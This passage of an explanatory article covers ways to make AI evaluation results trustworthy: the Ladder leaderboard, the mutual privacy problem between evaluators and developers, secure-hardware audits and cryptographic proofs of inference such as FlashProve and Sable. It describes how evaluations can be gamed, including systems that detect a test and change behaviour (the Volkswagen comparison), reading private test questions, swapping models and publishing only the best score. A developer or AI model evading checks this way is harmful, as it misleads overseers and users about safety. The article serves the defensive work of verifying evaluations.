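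Up to a constant factor, the largest errors in the published best score are

$$\text{ordinary leaderboard under attack: } \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}, \qquad \text{Ladder: at most } \left(\frac{\log k}{n}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $k$ is the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 makes the first expression ten times larger but the second only about 1.3 times larger. The price is that the Ladder's guarantee improves slowly as the test grows. Halving the error bound takes eight times as many items, while halving an ordinary standard error takes four times as many.

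Blum and Hardt also proposed a version that sets the margin automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. For two models that score around 70% on 1,000 items, with a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores, the margin would be about 1.4 points. When they tested this version on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle competition on photo quality, the ranking hardly changed. That competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the method does little harm to honest participants. The method also assumes that nobody uses several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

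The Ladder suits a competition, where people care about the best entry, but it is a poor way to report safety tests because it never publishes a decline. If a developer's new model did worse than its old one at refusing dangerous requests, the leaderboard would still show the old score.

### When both sides have something to hide

Attackers in a Kaggle competition can already see the questions. In a private test of a language model, the evaluator wants to hide the questions too, while the developer wants to hide the model. Bucknall and colleagues call this the mutual privacy problem. Let $P_M$ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and $R_M$ what the owner needs to know, and let $P_E$ and $R_E$ be the same for the evaluator. The problem arises when

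$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \varnothing \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \varnothing,$$

so that each side needs something the other wants to hide. For example, an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards, which the developer doesn't want to hand over. The developer may want to watch the evaluator's work to make sure it stays within the agreed limits, which would expose the test.

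Evaluators usually query a closed model on the developer's servers, so the developer receives every question. It may promise not to keep them, but the evaluator can't check. This is why the makers of ARC-AGI tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of puzzles and not on their fully private set. A developer that can read the questions and control the answers could in principle run the attack on the answer key, though hiring experts to answer the questions would probably be easier.

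Evaluators may also want to hide their methods. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the case of Volkswagen, whose cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as steering wheel position and then changed how their emission controls worked. This was possible partly because Volkswagen knew the test procedure in detail.

However, evaluators who keep their methods secret from a developer may miss problems it could have helped them find. After the group now called METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators might then spend time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but their work would be more independent.

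A neutral third party could see both the model and the test and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but developers would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on somebody they trust.

### Running the test in secure hardware

A special processor can take over part of the third party's role. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and isolates the programs inside it, even from the machine's owner. The process has three steps:

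1. The developer loads the model, and the evaluator loads the questions and the testing program.
2. The hardware runs the test.
3. The hardware signs a statement of what it ran and what the result was, and the parties publish the statement in a public register.

Anyone can then check the signature and confirm that the result came from that program and that model. Users can also check whether the model they are using is the one that passed.

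The method replaces trust in the developer with trust in the chip's manufacturer. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a workshop report from the research organisation FAR.AI, warns that the manufacturer must protect its encryption keys and that current products offer limited protection against physical tampering. That matters if the machine is in the developer's data centre. The report also considers current systems unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. An earlier demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe kept the model's weights secret but revealed its architecture to the evaluator.

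### Proving a score mathematically

Cryptographic proofs don't require anyone to trust a chip. South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, showed how a developer could prove a test score without revealing the model's weights:

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights, which commits it to one particular model.
2. Software translates the model's calculations into a long list of equations.
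3. The developer runs the test as usual.
4. For each output, the developer generates a proof that a model with the published hash produces that output from that input. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.
5. The developer publishes all the proofs with the outputs, so that anyone can calculate the score, or combines them into one proof that reveals only the score.

If the developer publishes the outputs, outsiders can also look for failures on particular groups. The single proof hides the outputs but is harder to produce, especially when marking is complicated. On a programming test, for instance, the developer would also have to prove that it ran the generated code correctly.

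A customer can later challenge the developer to prove that an answer came from the model with the same hash. This check would have exposed the difference between Meta's two versions of Llama 4 Maverick.

The main obstacle has been the time needed to generate a proof, though this has become much shorter in two years. The largest language model that South and colleagues tried had only 250,000 parameters, and proving one token took 46 minutes, although checking the proof took under three seconds. Another system from 2024, zkLLM, handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388 seconds for one run of Llama-2-7B.

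In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* introduced FlashProve, which proves that a response came from a model the provider has committed to. The same month, Solberg described a competing system in *Sable* and compared it with FlashProve.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion parameters, of which each token uses 16 billion | Qwen2.5-32B, with about 32 billion parameters |
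| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with ordinary running | 71 to 93 times the time needed to read the same text | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of one proof | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The figure for FlashProve's overhead comes from *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026). *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives a similar range of 70 to 95 times.

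According to Solberg, proving a 4,096-token request with Sable costs 6.4 cents and takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU. Proving one attempt at each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would cost about $13 and take about five hours, if each question and answer together came to 4,096 tokens. But Sable is meant for open-weight models, which outsiders can already test for less. If it were used on a closed model, about 19,000 proofs would reveal the weights, and a developer would reach that number with 19 attempts at each item of a 1,000-item test. FlashProve protects the weights, but many current models write more than 1,024 tokens of reasoning for a single question. FlashProve also proves only one token per request by default, though an option covers every token of a response using a looser standard.

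Both systems produce proofs about a slightly different model from the one that companies normally run. Ordinary models use rounded decimal arithmetic, whose results can vary with the hardware and the order of operations. The proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, so the developer must first convert the model. Solberg's converted Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86% of positions in a sample of text. On two other models, the conversion changed MMLU scores by up to 1.6 points. That is a small loss for most users, but it is nearly as large as the gap between models that score 70% and 72%.

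Song, an independent researcher, avoids the conversion by checking randomly chosen parts of the calculation that the company's ordinary software performed, allowing for rounding. This gives a weaker guarantee, because at the default settings a provider could skip or replace almost half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the computation would take 6.6 times as many checks. Song's method also hides the weights, but a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters still took about 450 seconds of GPU time.

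None of these systems proves much about an agent's surroundings. A proof can confirm what the model wrote after a web search, but not that the search engine worked or returned genuine results. The systems also don't solve the evaluator's privacy problem, which is keeping test questions from the developer. In the system that South and colleagues built, the developer sees every question. They suggest that a developer could publish a hash of a private test and prove that each new model did better on it, but readers wouldn't know what the models had got better at.

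If a proof covers the whole test, including the marking, outsiders can be confident that this model produced this score on these questions. That would rule out invented results and swapped models. A developer could still test many versions and prove only the best score. South and colleagues acknowledge that a proof is only as useful as the evaluation behind it. It can't show that the questions and answer key are sound or that the elicitation was adequate.
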